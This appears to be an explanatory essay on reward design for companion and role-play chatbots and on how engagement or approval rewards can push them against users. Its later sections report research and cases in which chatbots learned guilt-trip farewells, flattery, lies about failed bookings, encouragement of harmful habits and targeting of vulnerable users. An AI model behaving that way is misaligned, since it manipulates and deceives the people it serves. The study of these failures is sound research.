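On the valence scale used, fear scores −0.12 and joy scores 0.85, so the chatbot earns a reward of 0.97 for moving the simulated user from fear to joy. Human judges preferred one version of the trained chatbot to its untrained counterpart by 53% to 28%.

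### The mood of a simulated user

Tencent researchers have since built a much more elaborate version, *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a person who needs support, using an assigned persona, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, this simulated user writes down its "inner thoughts", updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers accordingly. The conversation lasts up to ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100, so a score of 80 gives a reward of 0.8.

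The chatbot is instructed to improve its friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". Training raised a small Qwen model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations with the top score from 2% to 42%. Training with a more reserved and demanding simulated user led to a score of only 66.4, perhaps because the chatbot rarely got a high enough score to learn from.

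The researchers call this reward verifiable because the simulator reasons through each change in the score. That reasoning can be inspected, but it doesn't show how a real person would have felt. Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce replies that DeepSeek-V3 in particular scores highly.

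During training, the chatbot began to praise users more and to use far more of what the researchers call deep empathy. This category includes telling the user a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot has to make up. The chatbot still rarely gave advice, though its advice improved the simulated user's mood more often. Someone who has just lost their job may need to hear about a deadline for claiming benefits more than they need comfort, but the reward reflects this only if hearing about the deadline affects the simulated user's mood.

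Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, working partly from Alibaba's Qwen-Character Team, score two things: the simulated user's negative emotion $a$, and a relational state $t$, which measures willingness to engage with or trust the chatbot. Each scenario defines a starting point, a realistic success and a clear failure. For movement towards success, the score is

$$f(x) = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}} - x_{\text{start}}}, \qquad r = \lambda f(t) + (1-\lambda) f(a)$$

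$\lambda$ is the weight on the relationship. Suppose an angry user starts with $a = 80$ and $t = 20$, and success means reaching $a = 30$ and $t = 50$. If the conversation ends at $a = 55$ and $t = 44$, the user has covered half the distance on emotion and four-fifths on the relationship. With equal weights, the reward is 0.65. Movement towards failure gets a negative score, down to −1. The training method also credits each turn according to how it changed the two states.

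Some scenarios involve comforting a user or repairing trust after the chatbot's own mistake. In others, called Charm, the chatbot opens a conversation with a stranger and is rewarded for building rapport. In a Defense scenario, the user pushes against a boundary and the chatbot should keep it while staying warm, which current models do badly. The formula includes only the user's state, not whether the chatbot kept the boundary, so a chatbot that gives in loses points only if the simulated user reacts badly to getting their way.

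*CompanionBench*, a 2026 benchmark for emotional companionship, found that the main failure of the models it tested was "substituting warmth for substance". It partly attributes this to evaluations that reduce a conversation to one score, which lets warmth offset a lack of help.

### Building a role-play reward model

People can also judge the fiction. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for role-play in four steps.

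1. They took a character profile and a conversation and generated five candidate replies.
2. Trained annotators ranked the five from best to worst. The guidelines covered storytelling, consistency with the character, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and "attractiveness", which means engaging the user through expressive language. Annotators weighed these in their heads and ranked by overall impression.
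3. The researchers split each ranking into pairs. Five ranked replies give ten pairs if every reply is compared with every other, or four if each is compared only with the next one down.
4. They trained a language model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Comparing only neighbouring replies failed because the differences between them were too small and inconsistent to learn from. Comparing all the replies worked, as did comparing the best and worst with the rest. Removing pairs that annotators disagreed on helped further.

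The finished model, RoleRM, picked the preferred reply in 88% of test pairs. General-purpose reward models reached about 70% at best, and some did no better than guessing. Their accuracy varied most on attractiveness, where the annotators also disagreed most. Meta's reward model scored 71% when all its annotators agreed, but RoleRM's test was easier. Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. Real replies often involve a trade-off, for example when the more vivid one is also slightly out of character.

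Two other designs change how replies are compared. *CPO* (2025) scores a group of replies against one another, which is closer to how people judge them. *Character-R1* (2026) adjusts rewards using statistics for groups of roles before GRPO training.

### MiniMax's list of mistakes

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, published in January 2026, describes how the company built M2-her, its role-play model, after three years of running Talkie and Xingye. Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models mainly by A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns they took. Each test could take a week or more. Users also disliked sudden changes in a familiar character's voice, even when the new model was supposedly better, and some switched back.

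To replace these tests, MiniMax needed a way to score role-play without users. It argues that a developer can count mistakes, which are "surprisingly objective" even though good role-play is subjective. Its example is a tsundere, a stock character from Japanese fiction who is cold on the surface and fond underneath. If the user asks, "Do you like me?", the character could blush and deny it or call the user annoying, and users will disagree about which reply is better. But MiniMax argues that everyone can recognize a simple yes as a mistake.

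Role-Play Bench scores long conversations. MiniMax sampled 100 character settings each in Chinese and English. The model under test plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, and repeats each setting three times. A language model, which MiniMax calibrated by hand, looks for mistakes on the character's side only. MiniMax says that results were similar when one fixed model played every user.

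The mistakes fall under three headings. Worlds covers garbled language, contradictions and broken rules of the setting, such as two characters who keep talking after saying goodbye and walking away. It also covers confusion over who is who, which is common when one model plays several characters. Stories covers repetition, stalled plots and changes of character that the story doesn't justify. User Preferences covers speaking or acting for the user's character, ignoring what the user did, mishandling the balance between safety and emotional interaction, and "AI Silence", where a reply is pure narration with no "hook" inviting the user to answer.

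The distinction between taste and error works well for some of these. Any reader would call it an error if a character forgot their sister's name. The tsundere is harder to judge, because after two hundred turns of slowly softening, a plain "yes" might be the best line in the story. MiniMax allows characters to develop if the change is motivated, but whether it is motivated is also a matter of taste. A missing hook is an error only if every reply should lead to another one, but a novelist can end a chapter with a quiet description of the sea.

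M2-her ranked first overall on this benchmark, first for Worlds and fifth for Stories. MiniMax says the scores correlate closely with how models perform among users, but it gives no figure for the correlation.

### Learning from regenerations and time spent

In the first of M2-her's two training phases, pairs of specialist models wrote practice conversations. A reward model chose among candidate turns, and another model periodically rewrote the latest part of the conversation to fix errors and improve the plot. MiniMax sampled characters evenly across types because its source material had too many "Domineering CEOs", which would have made the model's characters more aggressive in general.

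The second phase, online preference learning, used data on how people behaved when chatting with the models. A large team of paid annotators stood in for users inside the product. MiniMax recorded their likes and dislikes, when they regenerated a reply, and the length of their sessions in time and turns. It adjusted for differences between annotators and times of day, because models trained on the raw signals drifted towards clickbait or blandness. It also discarded examples that people had enjoyed but that fell below a minimum quality, such as broken text that happened to be funny.

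According to MiniMax, session duration was a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction" and turn count was a weaker, noisier one. It publishes no numbers and does not explain how it measured satisfaction. The claim about turns is plausible, because correcting a confused character adds turns and a user can linger over a moving reply without adding any. In Chai's test, too, the longest chats did not go with the best retention. But a long session can also mean that someone chatted for longer than they intended. Paid annotators are a poor guide to how often that happens, because chatting is their job.

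Regenerations are also hard to interpret. Chai labelled a retried reply as a failure, but users may also retry good replies. MiniMax found that its users' regenerations clustered at turning points such as a confession of love, where people kept trying for their own "perfect moment".

Reinforcement learning on these signals tends to narrow a model's output to a few safe patterns. MiniMax therefore tracks entropy, a measure of how varied that output is, and stops training when entropy drops sharply. The company found that role-play models often began to overfit by the second pass through the data. After training, it puts the new model into the product, and the annotators start again.

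### Adding scores up, or taking the lowest

A developer with several scores must combine them into one reward. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum. Its model takes a film clip, describes it, reasons about it, and then speaks as one of the characters. The reward combines scores for using the right format (weight 1.0), producing a line similar in meaning to the reference line (1.0), describing the images accurately (0.8), and giving observations and reasoning that make the reference line easier to predict (0.8).

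Immersion here means the character responds to the scene. For example, a character who often jokes should probably stop when facing giant spiders. When the researchers raised the weight on similarity to 1.2 and the last two weights to 1.0, the average test score fell from 73.1 to 70.3. They suspect the model had started matching the surface of the reference line at the expense of understanding the scene, though each score comes from a single training run.

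The KuaiRP models, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou built for games, use the lowest score instead. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), the reward is

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\; r_{\text{length}},\; r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each part is either 0 or 1. A reply passes on format if it marks actions and speech correctly, on length if it has 1 to 100 characters, not counting actions, and on diversity if no sentence is too similar to one the character used earlier. Two sentences are too similar if they share more than 40% of all the pairs of adjacent characters found in either. Because the reward is the minimum of the three parts rather than their average, a short, well-formatted reply that repeats an old line earns nothing instead of two-thirds of the reward.

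This reward also provides no further training signal once every reply in a GRPO group passes, whereas a score for how engaging a reply is can keep rewarding more engaging replies.

In the larger KuaiRP model, reinforcement learning raised the diversity score from 85 to 95 and the length score from 82 to 99, but character consistency barely changed. For characters from the game's own world, consistency had already risen from 85 to 91 during supervised fine-tuning. *Neuro-Symbolic Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Original Character Companionship and Interaction* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in preliminary experiments, where fine-tuning gave stronger personas and reinforcement learning gave better structural logic. Rewards of this kind seem to remove faults better than they create a personality.

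Much of what these designs reward, such as keeping characters distinct, remembering the plot and avoiding repetition, makes a story better for almost anyone. The rule against speaking for the user also protects people's control over their own characters, which they care about. If someone has spent weeks writing a pacifist, the chatbot should not make that character draw a sword. Such improvements may well lengthen sessions because people enjoy the story more, as they would a better book.

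### A rubric at work

Consider the user who is deep in a fantasy story at one in the morning. They play Ilse, a mapmaker, and the chatbot plays Maren, a smuggler captain. Ilse folds up her map and suggests anchoring for the night. In brackets, the user adds that they have work at seven. The model writes three candidate replies:

- **Reply A:** Maren drops anchor, promises to sail at first light and puts out the lantern.
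- **Reply B:** Maren agrees, then turns the map over and asks why Ilse's name is on the back, in her dead father's handwriting.
- **Reply C:** Maren finds the name, and Ilse bursts into tears and admits that she has always known.

A simple rubric based on Role-Play Bench might give one point for each of four qualities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the character and world | 1 | 1 | 1 |
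| Moves the story forward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves Ilse to the user | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the user something to answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **3** |

Reply B wins, and it would also be the only one to pass if the reward were each reply's lowest score. Reply C rightly loses to it, because the user should decide what Ilse knows. Reply A loses because it lets the scene end, but the user may have wanted that, and the rubric doesn't score the effect on the user's sleep.

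Without the row for hooks, B would still beat A by 3 to 2. If the rubric also had a row for letting the user go, as one that scores healthy boundaries might, B would win by 4 to 3. Because the row scores are added together, good storytelling can outweigh the user's need for sleep. B might be the right choice, though, if this user would happily go to bed wondering about the handwriting.

### Whose satisfaction?

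Scores for immersion and emotional appeal depend on the user, and Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. Five volunteers chatted with role-play characters for a total of about 5,000 turns, rating their satisfaction at each turn. For each volunteer, the researchers trained a simulated user on the volunteer's messages and had a language model write a rubric from the volunteer's ratings. The simulated users then chatted with 16 models, and a judge scored the models' replies using the corresponding volunteer's rubric.

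To test the rubrics, the researchers took pairs of replies that a volunteer had rated differently within one conversation and checked whether each rubric ranked them in the same order as the volunteer. Guessing would get 50% right. The personal rubrics got 61% on average when the judge could see how the user reacted next, and 55% when it could not. A general rubric for role-play quality got between 48% and 51%. A rubric rebuilt from MiniMax's published criteria got 47%, but the researchers used their own judge because MiniMax has not released its full method.

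These figures are rough because there were only five volunteers, but they suggest that a general rubric can barely be used to predict which of two replies a particular person will prefer. No model was best for everyone. Qwen3-Max ranked first for one volunteer and thirteenth for another. M2-her, first on MiniMax's own benchmark, came fourteenth overall.

Even the personal rubrics are based on ratings of single replies. With enough data, such a rubric might predict that Ilse's author would love reply B at one in the morning, but someone would have to ask them at seven whether they were still glad of it.

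## Why can a reward for engagement work against the user?

An engagement reward doesn't account for the answer that user would give at seven the next morning. The company knows only that the user kept writing past one, and it counts this in the story's favour. The case against engagement rewards starts with this missing information, and applies even to a company that means well.

Ideally, a company would train its chatbot on how much good each conversation does, but such effects are slow and hard to trace to single replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that training falls back on immediate, plentiful signals such as engagement. Engagement is a reasonable substitute up to a point, since people leave chatbots that bore them. But training rewards a reply for increasing engagement, however it does so. If a plot twist and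 a guilt trip are equally likely to get another message from the user, they receive the same reward.

The argument therefore holds only if some tactics keep people talking even though those people would reject the tactics if asked, and if the chatbot uses such tactics at least occasionally before reinforcement learning. The second condition is easy to accept for a language model trained on many novels about possessive lovers.

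### The farewell example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user says goodnight to a chatbot. In 98% of samples, the chatbot wishes the user goodnight, and 10% of users then write something more. In the other 2%, it makes a guilt appeal, such as "You're leaving me already?", and 35% of users write back, even if only to apologise.

The simplest rule that Irvine and colleagues used at Chai labels a reply engaging if the user writes again. A plain goodnight is the right reply to someone going to bed, but nine times out of ten the user doesn't write back, and the rule then labels it unengaging. A reward model that learns these patterns accurately will score the plain goodnight at 0.10 and a reply that makes the user feel guilty for leaving at 0.35.

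If the guilt appeal always scores highest, best-of-N selection sends it whenever at least one candidate contains it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the advantage, here 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the ideal chatbot gives

$$\frac{0.02\,e^{0.25/0.1}}{0.02\,e^{0.25/0.1} + 0.98} \approx 0.20$$

| Method | Goodbyes that get a guilt appeal | Goodbyes after which the user writes again |
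|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 2% | 10.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 20% | 15.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 75% | 28.8% |

A company that tracks only the last column would see an improvement from every method. Training can produce manipulative lines even if nobody writes or asks for them.

This reward model predicts engagement correctly, unlike the one behind Meta's version 12. But engagement is a poor measure of what the user wanted, so predicting it more accurately would not help.

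Real systems have some protection that the example lacks. An annotator comparing the two replies might reject the guilt appeal as needy, and a safety filter might catch it. But both work best on crude tactics and might miss subtler ones, such as a character saying goodnight and then mentioning a dream about the user.

### Users with inconsistent preferences

The example assumes that people will do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

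Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. System 1 acts on impulse, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. For a chatbot, we can treat each reply as an item. The average value of a reply to system 2 is $\bar{v}$, and $q$ is the chance, after each reply, that system 2 still wants another. The chance that a reply hooks system 1 is $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing instead. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ to the user are

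$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the replies they read afterwards on impulse. They lose $W$ on each of those replies and gain nothing. If $S$ would be negative, the user, who makes this decision with system 2, doesn't open the app.

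Suppose $\bar{v} = 3$ and $W = 1$. A company can then nearly double its session length in two ways.

| | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0$) | 10 replies | 20 |
| Replies stay interesting for longer ($q = 0.947$, $p = 0$) | 19 replies | 38 |
| Replies become more moreish ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.9$) | 19 replies | 11 |

The session lengths are identical, so the company can't tell from them whether it has nearly doubled the user's benefit or nearly halved it. If it keeps increasing moreishness, sessions grow to 30 replies, where the net value reaches zero. Past that point the user quits, so when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks where the user gets no net benefit from the app.

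Engagement can also be a misleading measure when users aren't acting on impulse, because it can rise when content takes longer to deliver what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A companion chatbot might similarly raise engagement by postponing every resolution in a story.

In the model, maximising engagement also gives users nearly the best result they could get if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. So the dispute is partly about how moreish companion chat is, and the answer may differ between a detective story and a roleplay with a jealous boyfriend.

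The formula suggests that people with few alternatives are the most exposed. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.5 because the user has fewer friends to see, they will put up with 50 unwanted replies per session before quitting, instead of 20. They also lose less by reading each one, but only because their alternatives are poor.

Kleinberg and colleagues designed the model for feeds of separate posts and videos, and they assume that users correctly predict how much they will overuse an app. Someone trying a companion chatbot for the first time may have no idea how much they will overuse it.

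### Rewards that the chatbot can influence

In that model the user's wishes stay fixed, but a companion that someone talks to every night may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can alter the preferences that determine their score. In its main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

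This happens because the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, and he makes most of them after he has been converted. Engagement rewards work the same way. Suppose someone downloads a companion app to chat for half an hour after work, and the character gradually becomes the only one they confide in. A few months later they want to chat for three hours a night, and the company counts all three hours as success.

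Scoring the chatbot by the user's original wishes would cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Scoring by the user's final wishes is worse still, since it gives the system an incentive to change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or be so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Some influence is also welcome, since many people go to a tutor or a therapist to change.

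### What training on single replies prevents

Changing what a person wants usually takes many messages, and reinforcement learning on single replies, like Meta's, does not directly reward a plan that makes someone dependent over a month. Carroll and colleagues confirm that a short horizon (the number of future steps that count towards the reward) rules out some kinds of influence and makes others not worth the effort. Rewarding a chatbot when users return the next week would weaken this safeguard.

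The guilt appeal, however, requires no planning, because the reward comes with the next message. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with clickbait, which is the best choice for a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead, even though it later reduces the user's trust. A longer horizon would help in that case because the loss of trust would count against clickbait, but neither a short horizon nor a long one is safe in general.

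Small effects can also add up without anyone planning it. If a chatbot pleads a little at every goodbye, its user may lose an hour of sleep a night, even though training scored each plea separately.

### Choosing releases by A/B test

A company can optimise its chatbot for retention without ever using engagement as a reward. This happens if it tests several versions on users, releases the one that the most people return to, and builds the next versions from that release.

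Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in simple simulations. In one, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next reward by a full point. Without an outer loop, programs trained to maximize only the immediate reward almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth of the programs with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although their own training objective still ignored future rewards.

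In a news recommender simulated by Krueger and colleagues, the same kind of outer loop predicted users' clicks more accurately, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations could change users, it shows only that selection can exploit such an effect where one exists.

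A company's release process is a much weaker outer loop. It might compare a few candidate versions every month or two, and each decision to release or reject one carries at most one bit of information. That is far too little to build an elaborate strategy for keeping users, but enough to choose the clingier of two candidates.

Before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tested the most promising of many versions on users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users excessively. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

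OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), confirms that the company launched the update because of positive signals from users in an A/B test, even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The account mentions no reward for returning to the app, but it does describe a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which probably made the model more agreeable. Training therefore helped produce the behaviour, and the A/B test, which might have caught it, supported the launch instead.

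OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. But the commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### People like absorbing things

Many people use companion apps because they want to be absorbed. A reader who stays up until three with a thriller is usually grateful to the author, and game designers work hard to make players want one more turn. On this view, engagement measures how well an entertainment product works.

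The economic model partly supports this objection. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case where more moreish content is also more enjoyable. With the same starting numbers as before, and $\bar{v}$ rising from 3 towards 4 as $p$ rises towards 1, the user gets the most value from sessions of about 12 replies, two of them unwanted. Removing all moreishness would leave this user worse off. But maximising session length would extend sessions to about 40 replies, where the net value is again zero.

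Worthy content does no good either if nobody uses it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall in *Recommendation and Temptation* that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. They conclude that a recommender should consider what people will actually choose and what they would otherwise be doing. An absorbing companion chatbot may be better for the user than scrolling through a feed, but not better than sleep before an early shift.

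So long sessions are not bad in themselves. But the objection is a weaker defence of training for engagement, because the reward would be the same if the user stayed out of guilt. The comparison with novels also has limits. Unlike a thriller, a chat has no fixed end, and the chatbot can respond when a particular user tries to leave, for example by saying goodnight.

### Return visits as a sign of benefit

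OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than session length, because someone who opens an app the next morning has had time to reconsider. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to return.

Evidence from social media suggests that showing users less low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook gave a random group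 of users fewer protections against clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

But Cunningham and colleagues say that the tests companies use to approve launches typically run for one or two weeks. Tests that short, like Meta's seven-day tests, could favour a version that people would eventually abandon.

Retention over several months is probably the best engagement measure for companions, but it can't show on its own that users benefit. People also return to things they depend on, and a notification can bring them back before they have thought about it. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used companions more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use predicted slightly lower well-being later. The study is observational, so it can't show that companions caused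 this, but it does show that people may keep returning without feeling better.

### The charge of paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues treat what people want when they plan ahead as their real preferences. Someone could reasonably object that such plans are often too strict, and that a lonely person who meant to sleep at eleven but chats until two may be better off for it. Adults make similar choices about wine and television for themselves. Some OpenAI employees made a similar argument around 2020, when the company was debating whether to let Replika use its models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend.

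This objection is reasonable when a chatbot lectures people about bedtime or ends conversations they want to continue, but not in the farewell example, where the user has already chosen to leave and the guilt appeal works against that choice. Users lose no options when a company stops rewarding guilt appeals. When a person has conflicting wishes, an engagement reward favors whichever one keeps them typing.

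It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when a user says at one in the morning that they want another chapter. Anderson and colleagues want chatbots to serve users' long-term well-being, but they propose pushback only as a mode that users choose, in which the chatbot explains any pushback and the user can overrule it. If a user has never asked for help stopping, respect for their choice favours writing the chapter.

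### Telling a valued habit from an exploited one

The simplest way for companies to learn what session lengths don't show is to ask people how much time they want to spend with a companion and compare the answers with how much they do spend. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference directly measures moreishness. Minimizing this difference shouldn't be the goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has no regretted use. A company could also ask about satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the replies are probably both valuable and hard to stop reading.

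An app can test whether users want to keep chatting by suggesting a break. Users who still want to continue will dismiss the suggestion, while those who have stayed on impulse are more likely to leave. If many people leave as soon as the app offers a break, they probably hadn't wanted to stay.

Another warning sign is longer sessions among fewer users, since content that leaves people wanting more drives some of them away while holding the rest. Most of Meta's launches look reassuring by this test, because engagement per user and the number of users usually rose together. But a week is too short to detect users who quit after two months.

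Companies can also find out why people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether manipulative farewells prolong conversations through enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger. Staying out of enjoyment would suggest that users benefit, while staying out of guilt would suggest that they feel pressured. Another useful test is whether a tactic still works once people understand it. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had begun to drift away from character chatbots after learning about their manipulative goodbyes. Readers, by contrast, generally still enjoy cliffhangers when they know how they work.

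Ratings are less reliable than they seem. Anwar and colleagues assume that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible for films. But Meta's users who gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye may have been expressing a warm feeling more than a considered judgement. Broader surveys have a different weakness, which is that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect, as Cunningham and colleagues report.

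Even a user's considered answer can mislead if the chatbot has helped shape it. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, compare this to adaptive preferences, where people come to endorse what their circumstances have taught them to want. Someone used to a companion that never disagrees may sincerely say that they no longer miss their friends. Asking users at sign-up and again months later would help identify such cases. There is little reason to doubt answers that agree, but if they differ, the user may have been manipulated or may simply have discovered something they like.

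A trial that randomly assigned some users to take a break from the app could provide further evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If companion users felt better after a month away, that would count against the habit, even if they had said beforehand they were content with it. If they felt worse, they might have lost something good or might be going through withdrawal, so the trial would have to last long enough for withdrawal to pass.

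## What do models learn when trained on approval or warmth?

The farewell example in the previous section used invented numbers, and we found no published experiment that trains a companion chatbot on simulated retention and then checks how it treats its users. The closest evidence comes from experiments that take well-behaved general chatbots, train them for approval or a warmer tone, and see what changes.

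### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separately trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, in four settings. A language model played the user.

| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
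| Therapy | Support for giving in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit and leave out its risks |
| Booking | Replies that didn't mention that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The conversation after trying something risky, such as smoking, and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
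| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10. After every round of conversations, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the chatbot with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). KTO suits thumbs data because it can learn from single replies labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs two replies to the same message. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

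Before training, the model behaved acceptably except in some advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the chatbot eventually gave harmful replies to every user who rewarded them. When a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, the trained chatbot called the plan "a clever one" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under this training.

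### Finding the vulnerable users

Because most people in therapy probably don't want encouragement to steal, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some had background notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement. The others, whose notes described them as independent, rewarded sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. The way training examples were selected may help explain this group's influence. The positive examples were the best-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, so if every vulnerable user gave a top rating, 2% of users would supply almost a third of them.

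The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they weren't described as gullible. When the vulnerable users instead liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so its imperfect targeting also harmed people who had never rewarded such replies. Companion apps store a great deal of personal information so that they can remember the user, and a chatbot trained on approval could use it to identify vulnerable users.

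Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often stayed the same after training, and in the 2% experiment there was no difference. Benchmark trivia questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it included a plan to recommend methamphetamine to a man three days clean, partly to "keep him coming back to therapy", although training had rewarded ratings, not return visits. This is weak evidence of a strategy, because the prompt contained repeated requests for deeper motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply.

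### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by continuing safety training alongside the training on approval. They mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up 75% of the training data. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was under control.

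They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations with harmful replies before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter they tested was reliably best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often let these replies through, even though it had been told that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

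In the therapy setting, the judge recognised harmful replies, and most of the conversations it kept were harmless. The chatbot still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones. For example, the judge might keep a reply that sympathises with someone's wish for a drink and says nothing against it. If users reward such replies round after round, training can push the chatbot further in that direction than any of the approved examples.

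### What simulated users leave open

These experiments show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate users for approval, but not how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would do the same. That seems plausible, but they did not measure how many would.

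Some of the settings were also artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, and people who took a risk always enjoyed it. In addition, the simulated ratings were the only reward in the main experiments, whereas a company would normally combine approval with rewards for accuracy and safety.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether a chatbot would learn to make someone dependent on it over weeks.

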